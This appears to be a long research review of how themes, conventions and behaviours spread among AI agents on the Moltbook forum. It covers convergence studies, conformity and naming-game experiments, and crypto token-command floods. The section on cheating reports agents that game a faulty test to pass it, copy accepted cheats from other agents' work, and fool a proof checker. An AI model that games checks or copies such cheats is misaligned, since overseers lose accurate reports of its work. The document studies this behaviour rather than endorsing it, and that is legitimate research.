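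Suppose Sprat made the fridge-door joke after fetching 25 posts, including Pilchard's. Sprat's owner has the full prompt, so a researcher can run the same model on it 1,000 times, then 1,000 more times with Pilchard's post replaced by one of similar length on another topic. Replacing the post is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt. If Sprat makes the joke in 40 runs with Pilchard's post and 10 without it, reading the post raised the chance from 1% to 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on the difference.

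The comparison needs many runs because most themes are rare. With 100 runs of each kind, the expected result would be four jokes in one kind and one in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the two-family example, this test would correctly show no contagion. A family A agent would make the joke in about 10% of the runs with or without its contact's post, and a family B agent in about 1%.

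The test is harder to set up if the theme is in the prompt more than once. If three of the 25 posts mention fridge doors, replacing only Pilchard's may change nothing, even though Sprat wouldn't have made the joke without at least one of them. Ogburn raises the same problem with people, since the effect of one friend isn't well defined unless the researcher also specifies what the other friends do. For a forum, the most useful comparison is probably between the original prompt and one with every trace of the theme removed, including any in the agent's memory files and earlier messages in the session.

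Agents also choose what to read. Without Pilchard's post, Sprat might have opened a different thread and found the joke there. The rerun therefore needs a saved copy of the forum that Sprat can browse, not just a saved prompt. It also needs the same version of the model. Owners can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely, but a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts.

Owners are best placed to run this test, since they have the prompts and control the agents. Moltbook has records of which posts it served, but not of what else was in the prompt or which model read it. An outside researcher can log and rerun their own agents, though these may not be typical of the forum. A few hundred volunteers with ordinary OpenClaw agents would make a much better sample, if they were willing to share logs that may contain their private messages.

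## Do communities grow alike because agents change or because different agents come and go?

Agents that join and leave can make a submolt's posts more alike even if none of them changes how it writes. In a study that tracks only the submolt's average, this selection can easily look like agents copying each other.

### A community that changes while its members don't

Suppose m/fridgedoor has ten agents that each post once a week. Four always make the fridge-door joke, and each of the other six writes about its own subject. Any two posts that make the joke have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has 0.2. Then three new agents that always make the joke replace three of the six.

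| | Agents that make the joke | Other agents | Pairs with the joke in both posts | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, before | 4 | 6 | 6 of 45 | 0.28 |
| All ten, after | 7 | 3 | 21 of 45 | 0.48 |
| The seven that stayed, before and after | 4 | 3 | 6 of 21 | 0.37 |

The departures raise the average from 0.28 to 0.37, and the arrivals then raise it to 0.48. The seven agents that stay don't change. Following only the agents that stay is a natural test of whether agents pick up the joke from each other, because the average for those seven should rise if they do.

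Selection explains how the agents who make the fridge-door joke ended up in one community, but not why they make it. They may share a base model or have read the joke elsewhere. If the three new members made the joke just as often in m/general before they joined, their move didn't change the number of fridge-door posts across the site.

### How quickly agents come and go

Selection requires turnover, and Moltbook had a lot of it. *Let There Be Claws* measured the time between the first and last actions of 15,082 early accounts. It was at least an hour for 40.8% of them, at least a day for 23.6% and at least three days for 13.1%. Accounts that joined just before the data ended had no time to last longer, so the drop in the average from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest means little.

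Zerhoudi and colleagues found 53,809 agents that acted at least five times over 40 days. By the end, 92.7% of them had been silent for more than two days, which the team counts as having stopped. That cut-off is short, since an agent that posts twice a week could easily be counted as stopped while still active. Even so, most of the agents that wrote Moltbook's early posts were probably gone by March.

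### What changed in 42 submolts

The main evidence on selection comes from *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, in which Li and colleagues followed 42 submolts for the 18 weeks up to 6 May. Each submolt had at least 50 agents and 500 posts, with 377,018 posts in total.

The study calculated the average cosine similarity between pairs of posts in each submolt each week, then fitted a straight line through each submolt's weekly averages. The line rose in 23 submolts. After correction for running 42 tests, the rise was significant in 12 submolts and eight had a significant fall. The average slope was 0.004 a week, or between 0.06 and 0.07 over the whole period.

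The 12 converging submolts were mostly small. Together they had 18,012 posts, under 5% of the total, while the eight diverging ones had about 25%. One converging submolt, m/usdc, accounts for nearly 30% of the average slope. Its similarity rose by 0.045 a week, which would total about 0.7 if it continued through all 17 weeks the submolt was active. A rise that large suggests that many of the last posts were nearly identical, which looks more like a template than a shared way of writing.

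The vocabularies of different submolts also became less alike. Li and colleagues measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often two communities use each word and is 0 when the frequencies match exactly. The average across all 861 pairs of submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52. The divergence increased in 816 pairs, and the increase was significant in 443 of them.

Some of this increase in divergence could come from having less text, because small samples exaggerate differences. For example, two agents that each pick one word at random from the same list of ten will differ nine times out of ten. The number of active agents on Moltbook fell more than tenfold after the launch, so later weeks may have had fewer words to compare, and the method doesn't correct for this.

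Changes in who posts where can also make communities' vocabularies less alike. When Goyal and colleagues removed agents that posted in more than one of the five communities they studied, the average overlap between the communities' 200 most distinctive words fell from 0.340 to 0.194. If such agents gradually left Moltbook, its submolts would grow more distinct without any agent changing its vocabulary.

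A submolt may also converge because it covers fewer subjects. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted each submolt's posts into five topics and measured the trend within each one. Similarity rose in 103 of 170 cases, and 27 of the trends were significant. By chance, about 85 would rise and eight or nine would be significant, so there is some convergence within topics, but it's weak. Much of the overall convergence could come from submolts settling on fewer subjects.

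A site-wide change, such as an update to a popular model, is a less likely explanation. Similarity still rose in 32 submolts, significantly in 21, after the team subtracted the site's average embedding for each week.

### Did the agents that stayed become more alike?

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis using only agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. Most of the 31 submolts with enough of these agents had flat or falling trends, and none of the submolts that converged overall had a significant rise among its long-staying agents. This result matches what the toy community would show and is the best evidence that the agents themselves weren't converging.

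*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found something similar in Moltbook's first two weeks. For each agent with at least ten posts, it compared the first half of those posts with the second. Most agents' content shifted only modestly, and was as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it. This result supports the conclusion only indirectly, because an agent can move towards its own submolt without moving towards the site's average.

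In the test of long-staying agents, a real trend could easily fail to reach significance because many of the converging submolts had few agents. For example, m/agentinfrastructure had 97 in total, and only some of them can have been active for ten weeks.

The agents could also have adapted so early that the test was unlikely to detect it. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of computer-based research on language and society, describes members of human forums who first take up a community's language and later stop adapting. If Sprat picked up the fridge-door joke in its first three days and then wrote the same way for 15 weeks, its posts would show almost no trend.

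### Did newcomers already fit in?

If selection helps make a submolt's agents alike, new agents should already resemble the submolt when they arrive. Li and colleagues took agents that first posted after week four and compared each one's first post with the average post in its submolt at the time. Across 21,849 cases, the similarity was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other submolt. New agents were more similar to the submolt they joined in 41 of the 42 submolts.

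However, this result may reflect the posts more than the agents. Sprat can post about backups in m/backups and about fridge doors in m/fridgedoor. Both posts will fit their communities, though Sprat has no particular affinity with either.

Li and colleagues' check of agents' profile descriptions can't rule out simple topic matching. They found that descriptions explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted, and that agents with generic descriptions fitted in too. But a description is a poor guide to what an agent will write about. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their description.

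The agent's full prompt would be a better guide, but researchers can't see it. An owner may have written "you are a security researcher, post in m/security", which would determine which submolt the agent posts in and what it writes about. That would still be selection, but by the owner rather than the agent.

Contagion could even explain why newcomers fit in on arrival. Moltbook's checklist had agents read the feed before they considered posting, so a newcomer may have had a page of fridge-door jokes in its prompt when it wrote its first post. Li and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish an agent that arrived with the joke from one that learned it from the feed a minute before posting.

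People learn a community's norms quickly. Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020), in *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, studied 65 political communities on Reddit with unusually high or low levels of toxic comments. They compared each newcomer's first comment with that person's comments in other political communities the month before. In r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with an average of 22.2% across political communities. Newcomers' comments elsewhere were only 2.9 percentage points less toxic than those of people who didn't join, but their first comments in r/NeutralPolitics were a further 13.2 points less toxic than their own comments elsewhere.

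Across all 65 communities, this quick adjustment accounted for about twice as much of newcomers' fit as selection did (0.59 versus 0.28 points for each point a community differed from the average). Anyone who looked only at how well first comments matched the community would have mistaken the adjustment for selection.

The same comparison is possible on Moltbook for agents that post in several communities. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 27.9% of 46,872 agents were active in more than one. To keep the subject roughly constant, a researcher could start with m/agenteconomy and m/agent-economy, two separate submolts with almost the same name. If an agent's style shifts towards that of whichever submolt it is posting in, the agent is probably responding to what it reads there.

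AI agents may adapt less than people do. Koshy, Zhong and colleagues tried to predict the words that people used in 112 Reddit communities in *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026). Predictions based on the assumption that people fully adopted a community's vocabulary were much better than those based on the assumption that they kept the vocabulary of the communities they came from. Combining the two assumptions gave slightly better predictions than either alone. Subject matter also affects this result, since someone who joins a photography forum will write about lenses whether or not they copy anyone.

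### Did agents that fitted in stay longer?

Li and colleagues also divided 12,140 agents with at least three posts into those more typical of their submolt and those less typical. The more typical agents stayed slightly longer, for an average of 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40, a difference of two days. If the groups started out equal in size and agents left at a constant rate, the more typical agents would make up about 56% of those remaining after ten weeks.

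Typical agents also posted more, at 8.1 posts a week compared with 6.8. The way the team measured typicality may partly explain this, because the weekly average for each post includes the same agent's other posts. An agent that posts often and repeats itself pulls the average towards its own writing, so it looks typical even if no other agent writes that way.

It's also unclear why fitting in would make an agent stay. Li and colleagues suggest votes as the reason, since typical posts score slightly higher, but there is little sign that agents respond to votes. An agent usually disappears because its owner switches it off or stops paying for the model, and the owner may never have looked at its posts' scores.

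### Could arrivals have caused the convergence?

Newcomers make a submolt more uniform only if they are closer to its average than the agents already there. Li and colleagues report that newcomers' similarity to the submolt they join is 0.47, which is higher than their similarity to a random submolt, but they don't compare it with the figure for existing members. If existing members averaged 0.50, newcomers would make the submolt more varied.

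The differences between submolts suggest that this may have happened. In the 12 converging submolts, an average of 27% of agents first posted in the second half of the study, compared with 54% in the eight diverging ones. In m/usdc, which converged fastest, only 2% did, or about 24 of 1,209 agents. So few new arrivals can hardly have caused the convergence there. Departures are a more likely cause, as are a few remaining accounts that posted the same thing repeatedly.

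Li and colleagues found the same pattern across the submolts. Those with more newcomers converged less. They suggest that a stable core helps a community develop its own language. That may be right, but it fits poorly with their claim that attracting compatible newcomers is one of the two main causes of convergence.

Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, studied why political discussion on Reddit became more polarised in 2016. They recalculated the change as if that year's new political users had matched the 2015 average. The actual rise was 2.17 times the recalculated one, although the new users wrote only 38% of political comments. Existing users also moved towards the extremes, and all groups did so at the same time, which suggests that they were reacting to the election. The arrival of more polarised users and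 a common cause both contributed. A similar calculation for each submolt would show how much of its convergence came from agents joining, agents leaving and changes in those that stayed.

### A theme can outlast the agents that post it

The agents in the retention analysis stayed for about three and a half weeks on average, and the study lasted 18 weeks. A submolt could therefore replace most of its members several times and keep the same running joke, as long as new agents already use the joke when they arrive or pick it up from earlier agents' posts.

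The submolt for the lobster religion, m/crustafarianism, may be an example of a community that kept its theme as new agents joined. It was active in all 18 weeks, and a third of its 153 agents first posted there in the second half of that period. Its posts didn't become significantly more or less alike. But the average agent posted there 47 times, so a few persistent accounts could have kept the religion going while others came and went.

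To tell whether agents changed or different ones arrived, a researcher would need to check whether each author is new to the submolt and what it posted there before. Counting authors isn't enough, because if 40 agents make the fridge-door joke in March and 40 make it in June, they could be the same 40 or entirely different ones. Only an agent that used to post there without the joke and then started making it has clearly changed what it writes.

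## What do controlled experiments show about spread between agents?

In several experiments where researchers chose what each agent read, agents followed each other nearly every time. The Moltbook studies found hardly any lasting change in what agents post after reading one another's posts. Much of this difference comes from the design of the experiments.

### How agents settle on a shared name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can agree on a name without anyone telling the group to agree. They used the naming game, which researchers had already run with people. In the main version, 24 agents on the same model play many short games in pairs:

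1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in random order, plus a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and the points it won or lost.
3. Both agents pick a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If they don't, each loses 50.

The prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a wider group, so no agent is trying to get all 24 to agree.

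At first, two agents match only about one time in ten. Suppose Pilchard and Sprat happen to match on F. Both will probably choose F again with their next partners. A partner that chose X loses points, now has an F in its record, and may switch. Each new F player makes F a safer choice for the others, until the whole group uses it. Groups running on three of the four models agreed within about 15 rounds of games across the population. Llama 2 70B, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed.

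This is clearly contagion, because agents with no record of each other's choices would have kept picking different letters. But the points gave them a reason to agree. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects that the experiment shows that models sustain a norm when they have a stake in it, but doesn't show which norms they would form from stakes of their own. Agents on Moltbook also don't face the experiment's 50-point penalty if they ignore the fridge-door joke.

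Critics have also suggested that the models recognised the game from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that they wanted to study models in an established setting, not to test whether conventions emerge under arbitrary conditions. Recognising the game could explain why agents repeat a winning choice, but it does not explain well why groups still favoured some options over others when the researchers replaced the letters with random strings of characters.

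### Preferences that appear only in groups

The letters are all equally good, so groups should settle on each equally often if the model has no bias toward any of them. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 70B agent with no record picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But groups of these agents settled on M in all 40 runs.

The preference appears in an agent's third game. After one game, agents nearly always repeat a letter that matched (99.4%) and switch after a mismatch (97.3%), whichever letter it was, so their second choices are still balanced, at 48.7% for M. After two mismatches in a row, an agent that chose M and then Q goes back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that chose Q and then M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Across the eight most likely records, the average chance of choosing M is 56.3%. As more agents choose M, it matches more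 often and its lead grows.

Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this effect of interaction. A joke that no agent favours on its own could still become the most common one whenever a group of them interacts.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the game to much larger populations by replacing live models with choice probabilities measured once from each model. Above a critical size, chance no longer affects the outcome, so repeated runs from the same starting conditions produce the same convention. Two separate forums could then settle on the same catchphrase, even though it spread from agent to agent within each forum. The match would suggest a common cause, and that would be partly right, because the model determined which phrase won.

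All these groups ran on a single model. *KoAGE* (2026) mixed four models and tested whether agents coin shared names for unfamiliar things. At least two agents ended up using the same name in 31 of 32 sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names, although the agent that proposed the name had spoken first in only eight sessions. In a mixed population, a few models may supply most of the phrases that the others adopt.

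### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in which every agent remembered only successful games with the same letter. They added committed agents that always chose the other letter and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else. The "stronger" letter is the one that groups usually settled on when they started with no record of past games.

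| Model | Runs won by the stronger letter | Population in the takeover test | Committed agents needed against the stronger letter | Against the weaker letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of a population needed to convert the rest ranged from zero to two thirds. At the low end, Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure. An earlier experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%. A single agent converted a Llama 3 group, but that test had only three runs and gave agents a memory of three games instead of five, so the result isn't strictly comparable with the others.

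It isn't clear that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a stronger letter. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time, and five committed agents were enough in either direction.

A handful of persistent accounts trying to plant a phrase on a forum might therefore replace one that the model tends to drop anyway, but they would have no effect on one that it favours.

### Following the majority

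Agents also follow one another when there are no points to win. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. They gave simple visual puzzles, such as deciding which of two coloured squares matches a third, to 12 models that can read images. They kept only puzzles that a model always got right on its own, then added up to ten wrong replies that supposedly came from other participants.

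Most models gave more wrong answers with every additional reply, and some ended up agreeing with the group almost every time. People's error rate levels off at 30% to 40% after three or four replies. An older test with text questions, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), also found an effect of group size. Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six other agents opposed it, and 32.6% when three did.

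Conformity drops sharply when the group is not unanimous. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that in Asch's experiments with people, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Bellina and colleagues made 20% of the replies correct, conformity fell markedly in the model they tested, Qwen2.5 32B, and it almost vanished when half were correct.

They take this as evidence that the model responds to social disagreement. A simpler explanation could also fit: language models tend to continue patterns, and a list that is half A and half B has no pattern to continue. Their better evidence comes from changing only who supposedly gave the replies. Models conformed more to scientists and judges than to unnamed participants, and less to children and chatbots. They also conformed up to 60% more when the replies supposedly came from their own group, even if the group was identified only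 by a letter. Replies presented as coming from far away or long ago had up to 30% less effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly found that a label such as "experts" mattered more than the size of the group.

These results make it hard to predict how much agents on a forum would conform. An agent could give another agent's post less weight because a chatbot wrote it, or more weight because the author belongs to its own group.

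Prompt wording also explains only part of the conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave dissenting agents a private opinion and let them follow a group conversation. Deleting the instruction to fit in lowered conformity by 14 percentage points on average across eight models, and deleting a statement that others seemed supportive lowered it by about three. Conformity persisted with both deleted.

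### When a group gets stuck

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured how majority-following competes with a model's own leanings. In each group, 50 agents running on the same model chose between two opposing opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw which opinion each of the others supported and stated its own choice. The agents had no memory and no incentive to agree.

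Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of the results fitted one formula for the chance that an agent picks opinion A:

P(m) = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The term h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that also runs from −1 to 1.

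Suppose 50 agents are choosing between two subjects, fridge doors (A) and backups (B), with β = 2 and a slight leaning towards fridge doors, h = 0.1. If they start evenly split, m is 0 and each agent picks fridge doors 60% of the time, so fridge doors take over. If only five of the 50 start with fridge doors, m is −0.8 and each agent picks fridge doors 5.7% of the time. That is less than the 10% who started with them, so support falls and settles at about 3.5%. The group stays with backups even though every member slightly prefers fridge doors. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.5, each agent would pick fridge doors 23% of the time, and fridge doors would recover. For β = 2, the group can get stuck on backups only if h is below about 0.27.

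The starting majority changed the outcome on some questions but not others. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always chose renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all the agents started out favoring fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, they chose self-identification from an even start, but almost always chose biological sex if 90% had started with that view. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a starting majority could keep Gemma groups on an opinion they would not have chosen from an even start, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT.

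Temporary pressure can also change a group's opinion permanently. The team added 35 stubborn agents that supported biological sex to a group of 50, then removed them, and the 50 kept the new opinion. A forum could likewise keep a theme after the accounts that pushed it are gone, as long as agents see what the majority is posting.

But majority-following makes it harder for a new theme to get started. If one post in 25 contains the fridge-door joke, m is −0.92. With β = 2 and no preference for or against the joke, an agent would choose it 2.5% of the time, less than the joke's 4% share of the posts it sees. This kind of conformity could keep a common theme going, but it can't explain how the joke grew from three posts to six hundred.

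### What survives retelling

A theme may change as it spreads. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studied this with chains of models, in which each model received a text, wrote its own version and passed that on. The paper uses the concept of an attractor from research on human culture, meaning a form that different starting texts move towards as people or models retell them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each retelling of a post closes half the gap between its length and 40 words. A 200-word post shrinks to 120 words, then 80, then 60, while a 10-word post grows to 25, then 32.5, then about 36. After ten retellings, both are within a fifth of a word of 40, so their lengths no longer show which post was originally longer. Tone or subject matter can converge in the same way.

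*Mind Viruses* reports a newer test on agents set up much like OpenClaw's. Two agents exchanged messages, then lost everything except their files, and the recipient went on to exchange messages with a new partner. The team followed ideas through up to ten such handovers. Some kept spreading at the same rate while their content changed almost completely. A message about American dominance turned into a technical note about the x86 and Linux systems the agents ran on. One about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a promise to treat other minds as real.

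The team says the ideas changed for two reasons. Agents retold them in their own words, often making them more acceptable to other agents, and blended them with the default SOUL.md instructions to be helpful and resourceful. Retelling therefore pulled the ideas towards what these agents were inclined to write anyway. On a forum, a theme that had passed through many agents could look like something they had produced independently from their shared model and files. Text that agents copied word for word kept its content much better, which gives templates an advantage over loosely worded themes.

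### How cheating spreads

The largest experiments on spread concern cheating rather than themes, but cheating can spread the same way, when an agent reads another's work and does something similar. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, fixing the design and predictions before each experiment. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report it if they couldn't solve the problem as specified.

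When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

That comparison alone can't prove contagion, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may invite cheating more than others. Vaid's later experiments solve this by planting the record:

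| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in an earlier experiment to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. So some of the cheating had a common cause, and the rest came from contagion.

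Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Approval increased copying but wasn't necessary for it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected example, even though the rejection signals that cheating isn't permitted.

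Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating spreads further than one step. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. All the agents ran on the same model, so this gap can't come from similar models being neighbours. These figures come from a single programming problem, and none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

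A cheat could spread to an agent from just one of its six neighbours, unlike an opinion in the majority experiments. This was probably because the cheat solved a problem the agent had, so the agent didn't need to see most of its neighbours use it.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the proof checker, and others came across the resulting proofs in a shared library. No one controlled which agents saw those proofs, so some might have found the trick independently.

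### Experiments with simulated feeds

Agents in these studies dealt with partners or teammates, whereas Moltbook agents read a feed. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) built a small forum where 12 agents with different personas posted about a policy question and voted on each other's posts for six rounds. In one condition, agents saw only the topic. In another, they also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. The study ran 448 trials with seven open models, including trials in two further conditions with planted posts.

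By the last round, posts by agents with a feed were slightly more alike in wording. Their average cosine similarity, calculated from word counts that give more weight to rarer words, was 0.008 higher for four small models and 0.011 higher for three larger ones. Chance is very unlikely to explain either difference, but both are small. Twelve agents make 66 pairs, so a rise of about 0.54 in a single pair would raise the average by 0.008. The design also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing other posts. Agents without a feed had the same topic, which left less room for a feed to make posts more alike.

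The other two conditions tested seeding by showing every agent one planted post per round, either from a single account or from one of four accounts making the same argument. Using four accounts didn't reliably change opinions more than using one. If that holds on a real forum, a person with fifty accounts gains mainly by reaching more readers rather than by making a view look widely held.

A post's position in the feed can matter even when an agent receives the whole list at once, for example by fetching 25 posts together. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), agents in the control condition directed 70% of their engagements to the first three posts. Language models often attend unevenly to a long prompt, so posts at the top of the list have an advantage even without scrolling.

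Evidence on like counts is less clear. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, simulated a feed like that of Weibo, a Chinese social network, with 558 agents that all ran on one small model. They varied the number of posts shown and what the prompt described as normal behaviour, and both affected engagement. How strongly agents responded to likes and reshares depended on the context. But those counts came from the agents' own choices, so agents may have engaged with a heavily liked post because it was appealing, not because of its count. The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues is better evidence that counts themselves have an effect, because it compared agents that saw counts with agents that didn't.

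### Why the laboratory effects are larger

Experiments make the material that might influence an agent hard to miss. In the picture puzzles, the prompt contained little besides the question and the other replies, whereas a Moltbook post competes with the rest of the feed and with thousands of words of instructions. *Mind Viruses* tested this difference directly by building a local copy of Moltbook. Methods that had produced messages that spread between pairs of agents failed when the messages had to travel through posts. Agents trusted social media less, and unrelated posts diluted the message. Even in the paired version, telling agents they were on a social network substantially reduced the spread.

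Agents in laboratory experiments also have to answer. When they can choose only Q or M, researchers can see in every game whether an agent followed its partners. A forum agent that reads the fridge-door joke can write about backups instead, or not post at all, so any influence from the joke competes with everything else the agent might do.

Agreement is also much rarer on a forum. Conformity was strongest in unanimous groups and nearly disappeared when replies were mixed. A feed in which 24 of 25 posts ignore the fridge-door joke is closer to a majority against it. Agents in the naming game also met the same few choices repeatedly, while a Moltbook agent may see a particular joke only once.

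Time also matters, but most experiments measure only the next response, when the other agent's text is still in the prompt. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Notes had more effect in *Mind Viruses* when agents saved them in SOUL.md, a file they read at every start. These agents passed on the saved message in 55% of attempts. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

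An influence that ends with the session would barely show in the forum studies, which averaged over as many as 20 later posts.

Payoffs probably explain part of the gap, although agents also conform without them. Vaid's agents couldn't pass the test honestly, and agents in the naming game lost points whenever they failed to match. Agents on Moltbook gain nothing comparable from repeating most themes. The crypto-token commands are an exception because they promised a gain and were easy to copy. Of everything that spread on Moltbook, they come closest to the laboratory conditions that produce the most copying.

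## How quickly did themes converge, and did it matter which model an agent ran on?

On 9 February, 96% of the posts on Moltbook were short commands for claiming crypto tokens. In the days before, agents' ordinary posts had shown little sign of becoming more alike. A theme can appear in many accounts within hours, while the average content of the whole site takes days to settle and individual agents never grow more alike. Fast convergence in one of these is therefore not evidence of fast convergence in the others.

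### The first two weeks

The themes that made Moltbook famous appeared almost at once. In Li's keyword searches, the first posts on consciousness, crypto promotion, the lobster religion and hostility to humans all fall within 30 hours. In *Moltbook Anatomy*, the blogger altsoph examined a copy, made on 30 January, of about 24,000 posts by 9,600 authors. The posts already included crypto scams, rants about the scams, complaints about the site's faulty API and discussion of memory loss.

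*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts up to 7 February and sorted them into topics. The largest topic was minting, which means claiming newly created units of a token.

| Date | Themes | Activity on the site |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | First match for consciousness (19:25 UTC) | 13% of posts promotional on 27 and 28 January |
| 29 January | First matches for crypto promotion (00:42) and the lobster religion (20:40) | |
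| 30 January | First match for anti-human manifestos (01:01); memory loss and crypto scams already present | Site counter shows 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts |
| 31 January | "My human" in 17.2% of posts up to the outage, consciousness in 10.2% | Nearly 43,000 posts a day, 21% promotional |
| From 3 February | "My human" in 4.4% of posts, consciousness in 4.0% | 28% of posts promotional |
| 7 February | Minting is the largest topic so far | |
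| 9 February | Token commands make up 96.0% of posts | About 371,000 posts |
| 11 February | | 33,790 active agents, the most on any day |

"My human" and consciousness had larger shares before the outage than after it, so they didn't build up gradually over the two weeks. But even a theme with a steady 10% share would have grown in number of posts as the site grew. It would have accounted for about 313 of the 3,130 posts on the counter Willison recorded on 30 January, and for 4,300 posts a day at the rate Li reports for 31 January.

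Even the size of the site is uncertain for those days. The copy that altsoph used has nearly eight times as many posts as the counter showed on the same date. The copy contains many duplicates, and the site may also have grown a lot between the two readings.

Some of the posts about memory loss came from a single agent, RosaBot. It wrote "Every time my session ends, I die", and altsoph found that it posted nearly identical versions every few hours. Measuring how quickly a theme spread would require the number of new agents posting it each day, which the table doesn't include.

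### What a token command did

A typical command looked like this:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

The four fields give the protocol (MBC-20), the operation (mint), the token (CLAW) and the amount (100 units). According to Ayan, the command was usually the whole post, apart from a standard title. Many commands went to submolts dedicated to them. Two of these submolts, m/mbc20 and m/mbc-20, received more than 412,000 posts in total.

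MBC-20 imitates BRC-20, a scheme for creating tokens by writing short records onto the Bitcoin blockchain. *MBC-20*, the project's page by floflo777, describes a program called an indexer that reads the posts on Moltbook and keeps track of the tokens. Owners can later claim them as ERC-20 tokens, the standard kind on the Ethereum blockchain. A post that cost almost nothing could therefore earn tokens that might be worth money.

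The scheme also rewarded posting early. The page's example of a new token has a maximum supply of 21 million units and a limit of 100, which in BRC-20 is the most that one mint can claim. If CLAW had the same settings, 210,000 posts would use up the supply, and later posters would get nothing.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of safety and social behaviour on Moltbook, analysed an early set of 137,485 posts and found the word CLAW 28,639 times. The same minting command appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names, about 18 times per name. The study suggests that a few operators ran many of the accounts, because the same families of names, such as "xmolt", also appeared in its analyses of other manipulation. Li counted 166 agents with names based on "xmolt". The 136 names may therefore reflect far fewer independent decisions to mint.

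Some accounts seem to have run on timers. Li found that accounts that posted at regular intervals wrote 64% of a cluster of 156 posts about minting CLAW, although they were only 15.3% of all scored accounts.

### The flood of 9 February

*MoltNet* counts 356,389 token commands on 9 February, about 247 a minute. That day accounts for 59.7% of the commands in its month of data.

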